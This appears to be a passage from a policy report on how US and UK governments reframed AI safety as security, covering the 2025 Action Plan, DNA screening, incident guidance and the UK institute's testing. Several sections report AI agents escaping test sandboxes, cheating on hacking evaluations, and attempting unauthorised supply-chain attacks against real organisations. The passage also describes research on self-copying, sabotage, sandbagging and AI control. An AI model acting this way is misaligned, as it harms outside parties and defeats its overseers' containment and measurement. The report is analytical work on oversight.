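Khlaaf and Myers West of AI Now went further and blamed part of the problem on AI companies and "AI safety" organisations, which they accuse of "safety revisionism". In engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings. They argue that AI researchers replaced this meaning with talk of alignment and hypothetical abilities, which made safety sound optional. Vance could then dismiss "hand-wringing about safety" and call for "reliable power plants" in the same passage, although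 power plants are reliable partly because of safety engineering.

Some critics also argue that talk of existential risk and an arms race has helped speed AI into defence. This criticism is hard to apply to Bengio, who wants treaties, but fairer of Amodei, who wants democracies to lead in AI and use it in their own defence. AI Now's directors, Kak and Myers West, said in Paris that the race narrows people's choices in ways that concentrate power in a few technology firms.

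Khlaaf and Myers West wrote in April 2025 that fears about AI systems' intentions relied on a "speculative ascription of autonomy". The agent breaches of 2026 make that claim harder to maintain. But an agent that breaks out of its test environment to cheat is also unreliable by ordinary engineering standards, so AI Now and Bengio may disagree more about terminology than about substance.

### What a security label gains and costs

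In political science, securitisation is the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in 1998. They argued that an issue becomes a matter of security when influential people persuade others that it threatens survival, not when it meets some objective condition. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) stresses that the audience must accept both the threat and the extraordinary response. It also argues that abstract dangers are easier to securitise, because people have no direct experience to set against the warning. Warnings about AI-designed plagues, for example, are harder to judge from experience than warnings about chatbots, which millions of people already have opinions about.

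By this definition, the securitisation of AI began before 2025. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) treats warnings of existential risk as attempts to securitise AI, and the Bletchley Declaration's language of catastrophic harm fits that description. In 2025 the two governments shifted their account of the threat's source from the technology itself to the people who might use it. Ministers' forewords to the International AI Safety Report show the change in vocabulary. Kyle and his French counterpart, Clara Chappaz, wrote in the 2025 edition that "safety brings trust". A year later Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, promised "security, opportunity and growth" and used the word "safety" only when naming the report.

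Guo and Zhang point out that a security label brings political attention, authority and resources, which may have helped the US institute survive. The theory may also explain why bias lost priority. A biased hiring tool is unfair, but few people would call it a threat to the nation's survival, so it can't justify exceptional measures.

Secrecy, one of those measures, does more harm in some areas than in others. There is good reason to keep a model's advice on making nerve agents secret, but secret tests for bias would be nearly useless to the people whom a model treats unfairly. Secrecy also hinders research on loss of control, because outside scientists need to check whether models detect the tests and change their behaviour.

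Guo and Zhang conclude that governments use the same words while governing different things. They analysed official texts from the European Union, the United States and China, and measured which words appeared near each other more often than chance would predict. The word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. The American texts included Biden's executive order, so the American result partly describes vocabulary that Trump inherited. The meaning of "security" also varied in 2025. Kyle wanted tests of dangerous models from any country, while Lutnick looked for deliberate malice only in rivals' systems.

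Laws seldom separate safety from national security. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) scores policies from 0 to 100 by how closely their language matches a description of each subject. The EU's AI Act scored 61 on safety and security and 53 on national security, while an annual US defence act scored 53 and 60. Twenty policies chosen as models of safety and security scored slightly higher on national security (54.7) than on safety and security (53.3). But both descriptions include cybersecurity, so the method creates some of the overlap.

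Researchers who distinguish AI safety from AI security give the critics more support. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff use the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, which is a number calculated from the message, reveals accidental errors but not tampering, because a spy who alters the message can calculate a new checksum. Detecting tampering takes a code based on a secret key. Accidents and attacks therefore need different tools, and a medical AI may be well protected against hackers and still be biased.

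Lin and his co-authors classify both bias and existential threats as matters of safety rather than security, as does *Security-First AI* (2025). An institute that took this definition of security literally would not work on the risks that concern Bengio and Birtwistle. But Lin and his co-authors also show how security can prevent accidents, since a hacker who takes over a driverless car can make it crash.

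Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) claims that both institutes "now focus only on security risks", and takes security to mean protecting AI systems. That does not fit Kyle's speech or his plans for a team on fraud and child abuse. Specialists have not agreed on what the term means. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, lists clarifying the language of "AI security" among its five strategic priorities.

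### The facts in dispute

Supporters and critics disagree partly about values, such as how much unfair treatment matters compared with a small chance of catastrophe, and partly about several questions of fact.

Experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe with nobody directing it. The breaches of 2026 strengthened Bengio's case that agents can act dangerously against instructions. Some of the experts who doubt him expect monitoring to catch such behaviour before it becomes irreversible, and the breaches did not settle whether they are right.

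Tests of what attackers could do with a model might also reveal a risk of losing control of it. A system that escaped human control would need some of the skills that a hacker wants, and both institutes planned to measure those. But a test of hacking skill does not show whether a model would use that skill unprompted. Testers would have to check for that separately, and the institutes' later work provides evidence of whether they did.

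In his letter to Parliament, Kyle left open whether any other public body examines frontier models for discrimination before their release.

Whether AI Now's warning is right depends on how often models fail at particular military tasks, and on whether commanders treat a good general evaluation as permission to use them. Outsiders will struggle to find out because, as Khlaaf and Myers West point out, companies keep the details of their models secret and armed forces classify how they use them.

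## What the 2025 AI Action Plan says about dangerous AI

Vance conceded in Paris that some safety concerns would remain, but he didn't name any. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, showed which ones the administration meant. It kept most of the government's work on weapons, hacking and unpredictable models, usually under the label of security or reliability. It recommended removing misinformation and diversity from federal guidance on AI risk, and it imposed no safety duties on the companies that build frontier models.

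Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, wrote the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The plan has three pillars. The innovation pillar covers deregulation, workers, science and the use of AI by business and government. The infrastructure pillar covers data centres, electricity, chips and cybersecurity. The diplomacy and security pillar covers exports, export controls and, at the end, the dangers of frontier models and synthetic biology.

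The Action Plan's proposals on dangerous AI appear under headings about control, evaluation, biosecurity and incident response, although none of its pillars deals mainly with hazards. The word "safety" occurs in the pillars only once, in "safety-critical".

### What the White House asked agencies to do

| Subject | Who leads | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), with the US institute and the National Science Foundation | Run a research programme; several agencies also to organise a hackathon where academics test AI systems |
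| Dangerous abilities of frontier models | The US institute, with developers and expert agencies | Test for help with cyber-attacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons |
| Adversaries' models | The US institute, with national security agencies | Look for backdoors, other malicious behaviour and foreign influence; check Chinese models for censorship and party talking points |
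| DNA synthesis | No lead named for the screening rule; the White House science office for data sharing | Make federally funded institutions use suppliers that screen orders and customers; help suppliers share data on suspicious customers |
| Incident response | NIST, including the US institute | Add AI to the standards and procedures of incident response teams; update federal playbooks |
| Secure-by-design systems | The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence | Refine military guidance on AI; publish an assurance standard for intelligence agencies |

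The White House called these "recommended policy actions" and gave none of them a budget or completion date. It came closest to a timetable in recommending that the US institute host meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year. The deadline for DNA screening, around the start of August 2025, came from an executive order on biological research that Trump had signed in May.

The AI Action Plan's passage on interpretability, the study of why a model produces the outputs it does, is close to the hazard frame because it describes a problem that exists without any hostile state or criminal. The plan acknowledges that engineers often can't explain a model's output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It presents solving this as a way to let the government use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security, but doesn't say how much the armed forces should rely on such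 models in the meantime. Elsewhere it calls for the military to adopt AI "aggressively" while keeping its use secure and reliable.

The AI Action Plan also lists "AI control systems" as a research subject without defining the term. Safety researchers use "AI control" for methods that stop a model from doing damage even if it has the wrong goals. If DARPA interpreted the phrase that way, its programme would help address loss of control, whatever the reason for funding it.

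The officials wanted the US institute to test the most powerful American models because they thought the risks in them were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would soon have. A supporter of the hazard frame would want the same models tested for different dangers. Biden's order had included models that evade human control through deception, whereas the plan lists weapons, cyber-attacks and "novel security vulnerabilities". That last phrase might cover a deceptive model, but testers are not obliged to read it that way.

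The proposals on Chinese models cover both backdoors in software, such as the software that runs a power station, and chatbots that repeat Communist Party talking points. A backdoor of that kind is a security problem by any definition, while the chatbots may mislead their users, but testing them for this is closer to checking a newspaper for propaganda. Such testing also means that the government kept examining some AI systems for political distortion while removing misinformation from its own risk guidance.

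DNA screening is the plan's most demanding item. An AI model may help somebody design a dangerous virus, but that person still needs physical DNA, which laboratories often order from specialist companies. Screening those orders works regardless of which model, if any, produced the design. The Biden administration had used the same approach in April 2024. Its *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that said they screened orders. Trump's officials asked for more than Biden had, calling for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

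The AI Action Plan calls for preparations to limit the damage to critical services "if systems fail", which can happen without an attacker. Its passages on secure-by-design systems deal mostly with people who interfere with AI, for example by corrupting its training data. But they also call for systems in safety-critical uses to have instruments that detect shifts in performance, which would catch some accidents too.

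### Risk guidance, state laws and open models

Other parts of the plan weaken or narrow its items on hazards. In the plan, officials told NIST to delete references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework lists the features of trustworthy systems, such as being valid, safe, secure and "fair with their harmful biases managed".

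The instruction doesn't mention bias, so NIST could follow it fully and still advise a bank to check whether its lending model treats similar customers differently. Removing references to misinformation is a more definite loss, because the Bletchley signatories, including the United States, had singled out disinformation as a special concern. NIST has been slow to make the deletions. In 2026 its website still described the revision as in progress, and the version of the framework's core that NIST displayed still had a category on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce.

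The White House also pressured states that regulate AI. It told the federal budget office to work with agencies that distribute AI-related money to consider a state's "regulatory climate" and limit funding where the state's rules might make it less effective. It asked the Federal Communications Commission to look for state AI rules that obstructed the commission's work. The White House said it did not want to interfere with "prudent" state laws that weren't unduly restrictive, but it gave no test for which laws qualified, so officials considering a safety law would have had to guess how much funding their state might lose.

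The plan's support for open-weight models raises a more direct safety problem. Anyone can download and modify these models, so people can strip out the safeguards, and a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The officials gave good reasons for supporting open weights. Start-ups don't have to depend on one supplier, hospitals and agencies can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and researchers can study the model itself. The officials also saw "geostrategic value" in having the world build on American models. The plan lets developers decide whether to release weights and doesn't make release depend on the national security tests proposed in the later pillar.

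### How people read the plan in 2025

Many people who worried about AI risk liked the plan more than they had expected to. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the proposals "far superior to the rhetoric", though a few ambiguously worded points worried him. A contributor to Lawfare, a national security law website, attended several AI happy hours on Capitol Hill in the days after the release and reported that the safety community generally applauded the plan. The items on hazards had pleasantly surprised people there, and the contributor thought this was understandable given Trump's order on dominance and Vance's remarks.

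The comparison with the Paris speech explains much of the applause, because a research programme on AI control was a large concession by that standard. Unlike Biden's order, though, the plan had no reporting duty. Mowshowitz himself had second thoughts after seeing how positive everyone else was, and wrote in a later exchange that he should have stressed more that he found the rhetoric and the administration's "overall policy path" terrible.

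Businesses mostly praised parts of the plan that didn't concern dangerous AI. In endorsements collected by the White House and archived by the American Presidency Project, the chip designer Arm welcomed faster building of data centres and help with exports, while the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, supported the work on infrastructure, permits and training. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, liked the focus on AI's "positive benefits". Companies had little reason to object to the hazard items, which called only for their cooperation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) called the plan a giant leap in the right direction, though only a beginning. *White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation* (Edwards, 2025) reported that some critics thought the White House was doing the big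 technology companies a favour.

One of the sharper criticisms came from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that shared many of the plan's goals. AEI's *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* expressed little concern about the lack of safeguards against biased algorithms, which existing law might handle better. Its larger concern was that the plan was "conspicuously silent" on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and that this silence could leave the country exposed to machines that outthink their creators and act against them. The research on control partly answers this objection, but the White House presented that research as a way to make today's systems useful to the armed forces, so AEI was right that the plan did not discuss the longer-term danger.

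*Trump's AI Action Plan*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China, graded the plan "would be real nice if it happens". It doubted that the government could hire the talent it needed without substantial funding and new pay scales, and noted that salaries at West Point could not legally exceed $225,000. The complaint was about military colleges, but it applies equally to the US institute. The White House told the institute to recruit leading AI researchers but did not promise it any money to pay them.

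### What agencies had done by December 2026

The Wilson Center's audit, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), counts 103 recommendations in the plan. By 27 August 2026 the administration had produced the required public output for seven, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine. The auditors could not verify the other 33 from public records. They found the most progress on recommendations that a department could satisfy by issuing a document.

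The hazard items mostly follow that pattern. The documents came late, and several use the phrase "super intelligence" because Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", a change that did not affect legal definitions, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*.

#### DNA screening

The White House issued its new DNA policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the May 2025 order. When it takes full effect in October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the main requirements:

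- Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with screening tools that NIST has verified.
- They must verify who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
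- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

NIST itself will also attack the screening tools to see whether they work. The health department will keep the public list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). These measures provide the enforcement that the government's plan called for and make DNA screening the clearest case of a hazard policy that grew stronger under Trump.

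The policy still has large gaps, however. Privately funded laboratories don't have to use approved suppliers, and a supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises other gaps that specialists described to the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that a would-be terrorist might split an order into pieces too short for the screening rule and spread them across suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University was unsure that NIST would get the money for all its new work in the short time available. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

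AI developers have almost no part in this system. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on those who develop AI models or biological design tools. A related July 2026 policy on dangerous life sciences research also does not apply to purely computational work unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a hostile country. That exception clearly reflects the security frame, because whether the policy covers the same computational work depends on who is involved.

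#### Incidents and control

The work on incident response went further than the plan in treating AI itself as a hazard. In May 2026 more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents, which the agency linked to the plan. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), its report on the workshop, published that November, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". The agency still listed updating its main guidelines on cyber incidents as future work.

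In October, NIST, NSA and CISA had already published a more specific document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. Stealing a file counts if the agent does it on its own initiative to finish a task, but not if a hacker tricks the agent into it.

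The voluntary guidance, which the National Security Agency helped write, deals with loss of control without calling it that, and is organised around ordinary cybersecurity practice. It recommends that developers limit agents' access to systems and build ways of shutting them down quickly. The agent breaches of 2026 probably influenced it more than one paragraph in the 2025 plan did, but the plan had given NIST a reason to work on the subject before those breaches made it urgent.

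#### Testing, secure design and interpretability

The US institute has published evaluations of several Chinese models, but the Wilson Center could not find out how other agencies use the results when buying software or protecting infrastructure. On 24 November the institute also asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

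Work on secure design was also at the draft stage. NIST had published an initial analysis of security gaps in AI data centres. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and ways to reduce the damage, open for comment until 18 December. The draft gives engineers a common vocabulary but doesn't require them to adopt any security measures.

The Wilson Center's account of the year's progress doesn't mention the DARPA programme on interpretability and control. That proves little, because the auditors could not verify a third of the recommendations and some defence research is secret. But the programme, which had impressed people worried about loss of control more than any other item, has less publicly documented progress than DNA screening or incident response.

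### State laws and the March 2026 framework

The administration moved against state AI laws faster than it acted on most of the plan's hazard items. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a process for identifying state laws to challenge and tied that process to federal grants. The following month the Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge such laws, according to the Wilson Center. The executive order also required Trump's advisers on AI and science to draft a national policy for Congress, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* (2026).

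*White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes the result, the National Policy Framework of 20 March 2026, as a set of nonbinding recommendations. The framework contains one clause about dangerous frontier models. The White House (2026) wanted Congress to ensure that national security agencies had enough technical skill to understand what the models could do and made plans to "mitigate potential concerns", including by consulting developers. The clause appears in a chapter on American communities, between a recommendation on scams against the elderly and one on grants for small businesses.

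The framework includes little else from the 2025 plan's items on hazards. It has no proposals on interpretability, DNA screening or incident response, though agencies could continue that work without new laws. The one clause that was kept also refers to "the national security enterprise" and does not name the US institute, the civilian body that the plan had put in charge of testing.

The White House was much firmer about protecting children. It asked Congress to set rules for checking users' ages and to require AI services that minors are likely to use to reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It did not propose any legal duties on AI companies for catastrophic harms.

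It also asked Congress to override state laws that put "undue burdens" on AI. States could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, decide where data centres go, and set rules for their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development or penalise a developer when someone else used its model to break the law. For example, a state could prosecute someone who used a chatbot to plan a poisoning, but could not require the developer to test for such uses before release.

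The 2025 plan cited national security as the reason for government scientists to test frontier models. Eight months later, the White House also cited the national security implications of AI development to partly justify keeping states from regulating how companies build those models. At the same time, it asked Congress not to create any new federal body to write rules for AI.

Other proposals before Congress included a sweeping bill from Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. By mid-November 2026, Congress had passed no law giving federal agencies broad authority to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

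## What the UK institute has done since the change of name

When Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, he said its work "won't change". Over the next 22 months the AI Security Institute kept almost all of its old subjects and greatly expanded its research on loss of control. Bias, which Kyle had ruled out as a subject, does not appear in the institute's list of posts. Ministers gave the institute more money but no legal powers, and in September 2026 Anthropic released a model without letting the institute test it first.

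### Staff, money and priorities

The institute employed more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. In October 2026 the minister for AI said it had "over a hundred" technical experts (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Some of that growth came before the renaming, and "technical experts" may be a broader group than "researchers".

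The October 2026 budget gave the institute an extra £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than the £100 million its predecessor taskforce started with, but the two sums may cover different numbers of years, so they are a poor guide to annual spending.

Ministers also funded related work outside the institute's budget, promising £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that a further £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan was for AI biosecurity and a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The defence plan was therefore funding work on a concern of the hazard frame, agents that go beyond their instructions.

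The institute has changed less in its priorities than in its size. Less than four weeks after the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* described technical work on two problems it called "security risks": people misusing AI to cause large-scale harm, and developers losing control of highly intelligent systems.

The institute published its full research agenda on 6 May 2025. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* lists the priorities as cyber-attacks, human control of AI, disruption to society and AI's influence on people's opinions. Each area the government had planned to test in 2023 had a successor in the agenda. The main change was that the institute, which had begun by measuring risks, now put more effort into reducing them through better safeguards and research on alignment and control.

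### Which subjects grew and which disappeared

The AI Security Institute keeps a dated list of its posts, and the entries from February 2024 to October 2026 allow a rough comparison of its work before and after the change of name. The list leaves out whatever the institute does in secret, which probably includes much of its work on weapons.

| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming | Change |
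|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | General tests of leading models | Simulated attacks on whole networks; tests of single models; a running estimate of progress | Grew |
| Loss of control | Early work on safety cases | Tests for self-copying, sabotage and hidden abilities; grants for outside researchers | Grew |
| Chemistry and biology | General tests of leading models | Studies of safeguards for biological AI tools | Continued |
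| Influence on people | A study of whether people want human-like AI | Experiments on persuasion, voters and flattery | Grew |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | None listed | A way to measure help with fraud; work with experts on abuse images | New |
| Effects on work | None listed | A pilot study of productivity | New, small |
| Bias | None listed, though the institute had invited grant applications on it | None listed | Disappeared |

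A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The institute filed three posts under that heading, the last of them four days before the renaming, and four under "control", all after the renaming. It still uses the older idea, as its alignment team now sketches safety cases to find gaps in proposed methods.

Bias had been a small subject for the institute even before Kyle excluded it, and the exclusion did not end the institute's support for research on social harm in general. In April 2025 it awarded 20 grants from a programme on AI's wider effects on society, which it had opened under its old name and which offered up to £200,000 per project.

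### The Trends Report and the hacking tests

Kyle had told his Munich audience that Britain would share test results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. The institute became more open in December 2025, when it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report. Until then it had mostly shared results within government and with AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

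The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) brings together two years of tests on more than 30 models. It covers five areas, which the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. Autonomous behaviour and human influence need not involve a criminal or a hostile state. The report's cover carries the words "safety", "security" and "opportunity" side by side.

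The institute's best-known measurement is the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish on their own, based on roughly how long a human expert would need. It had estimated that this length doubled every eight months. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported that the doubling time had fallen below five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released after that were improving faster still. A drop from eight months to five raises annual growth from a little under threefold to more than fivefold.

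These figures come from what the institute calls a narrow set of tasks. Its researchers also found that models solve harder problems when given more computing power, so an estimate of progress depends partly on how much the testers allow. In July 2026 they reported that models had cheated in every one of the institute's evaluations of hacking ability. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can score higher than its skill deserves. These two problems probably don't explain the upward trend, but they make the exact doubling time less certain.

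The institute tests individual models with two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a mock network in which the model must carry out a long series of steps, as a real intruder would. In March 2026 the institute published results for seven models on two ranges it had built.

The institute published its test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview the following month. The model continued the earlier improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and did much better than its predecessors on the multi-step simulations. The simulation result is more worrying because a real attack usually fails if the attacker gets stuck at any stage. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the simulations from start to finish.

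The institute also measured how long such abilities take to reach open-weight models, which anyone can download. Through most of 2025, these models matched the hacking skills of closed models released six to ten months earlier. By mid-2026 the gap was four to seven months. A company that restricts a dangerous model therefore gives defenders only about half a year before attackers can get a similar model without restrictions.

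All of this is compatible with the security frame, and the institute would probably have done most of it under any name.

### Research on loss of control

The British institute has looked for models that misbehave without an attacker, though critics of the new name feared that testers focused on attackers would miss them. RepliBench, which it released in spring 2025, measures whether a model has the abilities it would need to copy itself without help. Other researchers at the institute ran an "auditing game", in which one team prepares models that hide their abilities by deliberately scoring low and another team tries to identify them. They used the game to compare ten detection methods.

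It also began to test what models tend to do, not just what they can do. In November 2025 it described alignment tests of three Anthropic models, including an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it published an update on how it tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Tests of hacking skill don't measure whether a model will carry out such attacks without permission, as this test did.

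The Alignment Project is the institute's largest effort to get outsiders to work on alignment. In February 2026 it announced a first group of 60 projects and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. If all the money went to the first group, each project would get an average of £450,000.

The institute's alignment team explained its approach in May 2025. The team takes a promising method, sketches an argument that it would make a system safe, and looks for steps that nobody can yet justify. It expects to turn many of these gaps into well-defined problems for specialists in established fields such as theoretical computer science. The team thought no known technique would be reliable for systems beyond human-level general intelligence, which is a strong reason to fund new ones.

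#### The institute's own incident

In the summer of 2026, the institute caused an incident of the kind it studies when AI agents in a routine hacking evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It later investigated why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted an unapproved supply-chain attack.

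The institute had some warning that its test environments might not be secure. In April it had described putting an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program. The agent worked out which organisation was testing it, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research history, despite precautions against this.

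Narayan told Parliament that the institute had stopped all the relevant activity and investigated, and that it was tightening limits on internet access, adding live monitoring and building stronger sandboxes. He said that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this and similar incidents at AI companies. That is reassuring about the technology but embarrassing for a body that advises others on how to contain it. To its credit, the institute published a detailed account of the failure.

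#### Advice to the prime minister

In May 2026 the institute published a report on how well people can oversee AI systems and how that oversight could weaken as models improve. Six months later its directors sent a broader warning to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors thought AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were highly uncertain. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

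Burnham published the letter on 30 November and told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He put human control first even though a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions days earlier, which he said AI had probably assisted, gave him an obvious reason to talk only about attackers. Kyle had left loss of control out of his 2025 press release, and less than two years later the renamed institute had helped make it the prime minister's main message on AI.

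### Persuasion, flattery and work

The institute also continued to study effects of AI on people that don't involve an attack. In September 2025 it published lessons from a large study of voters who use chatbots for political information. In December *Science* published the institute's large-scale experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive.

Kyle had told the institute to stay away from freedom of speech, which made persuasion a delicate subject. But persuasion is also relevant to security, since a hostile state could run persuasive chatbots during an election. The two studies are good evidence that the institute continued to work on social effects, but they don't show that it could have done so without a link to security.

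Some smaller projects had much less to do with security. In February 2026 the institute reported on a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity in common tasks. In April it found that the wording of a user's question affects how much a model flatters the user or agrees too readily. In June it released a five-language test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

### Political cover or a narrower mission?

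This record may mean that the new name gave political cover to scientists who carried on as before, or that the work survived only where somebody could describe it as security.

The growth of alignment research fits both readings. It supports the first if security requires an attacker, as many specialists define it, because most alignment research would then not qualify. But Kyle had called loss of control a catastrophe to avoid at all costs, and the institute listed it among "security risks" within weeks. If any sufficiently severe danger counts as security, the second reading predicts the same growth.

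The smaller projects are better evidence for deciding between the two readings. Flattery and office productivity are not threats to national security in any ordinary sense, so the second reading implies that the institute would not have studied them, yet it started work on both after the renaming. Bias is the only topic it clearly dropped, and bias is at least as plausible a security matter as productivity. Kyle had excluded it by name on the first day. Political sensitivity probably explains this better than any general rule about security, especially as many people in Washington associated bias research with diversity programmes.

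The institute was already working on loss of control before the agent breaches of 2026. It announced work on safety cases for loss of control in August 2024, published on control methods in April 2025 and released several more studies before the end of that year, so the breaches did not force it back to a subject it had neglected.

The second reading better explains the new money. Ministers announced large sums for biosecurity, cyber defence and incidents involving agents, and nothing comparable for AI's effects on opinion or work. So the new name seems to have protected most of the institute's existing work, while the security case helped decide which work would grow fastest. The best test would be to compare each team's spending before and after February 2025. If the teams on human influence and society had grown as fast as the hacking team, the first reading would be enough on its own.

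The institute still uses the word "safety". In 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft "to strengthen frontier AI safety" and a joint statement with Germany on "safety and security".

### Testing by permission

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the science department, and it still has no legal right to demand models from developers. Instead, it has made voluntary agreements with them. It has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on security, expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and added an agreement with Microsoft in May 2026.

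The arrangement's one strength is that companies that cooperate willingly can give testers early versions, technical help and information that a law might not cover. The alignment tests on the unreleased Opus 4.5 depended on this kind of cooperation.

The institute's weakness became obvious in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that both companies would withhold further models from the institute.

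The interruption was short. On 12 October, Narayan said that access before release would continue, after what *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) describes as a White House hold. The same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government.

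Britain had therefore needed consent from both the companies and Washington. A British law could not fully solve this problem, because the developers are American and would probably obey their own government first if given conflicting orders. But a legal duty to submit models before selling them in Britain would give the companies a reason to resist a US hold on submission, or at least to delay the British release.

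### The AI law that has not arrived

In July 2025 the British government still said it intended to legislate on AI. By early December 2026 it had not committed to a law on frontier models.

On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough and what incidents the companies had to report. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), cited a case in July in which OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. In his statement to Parliament three days later, Narayan listed new spending, guidance and cyber-security measures, but no new duty for developers to test their models or let the institute test them.

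At the Labour Party conference a few weeks later, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned "superintelligence". He said copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country, and that Britain also lacked the necessary power and data centres. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

Lawyers were unconvinced, and John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was overstating the law (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A developer who copies protected works without a licence may face a civil claim from the copyright owners, but that is not a ban on training. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, it had to abandon its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training happened in Britain.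 Even if Narayan were right, his ban would not stop people in Britain from using a dangerous model built in California.

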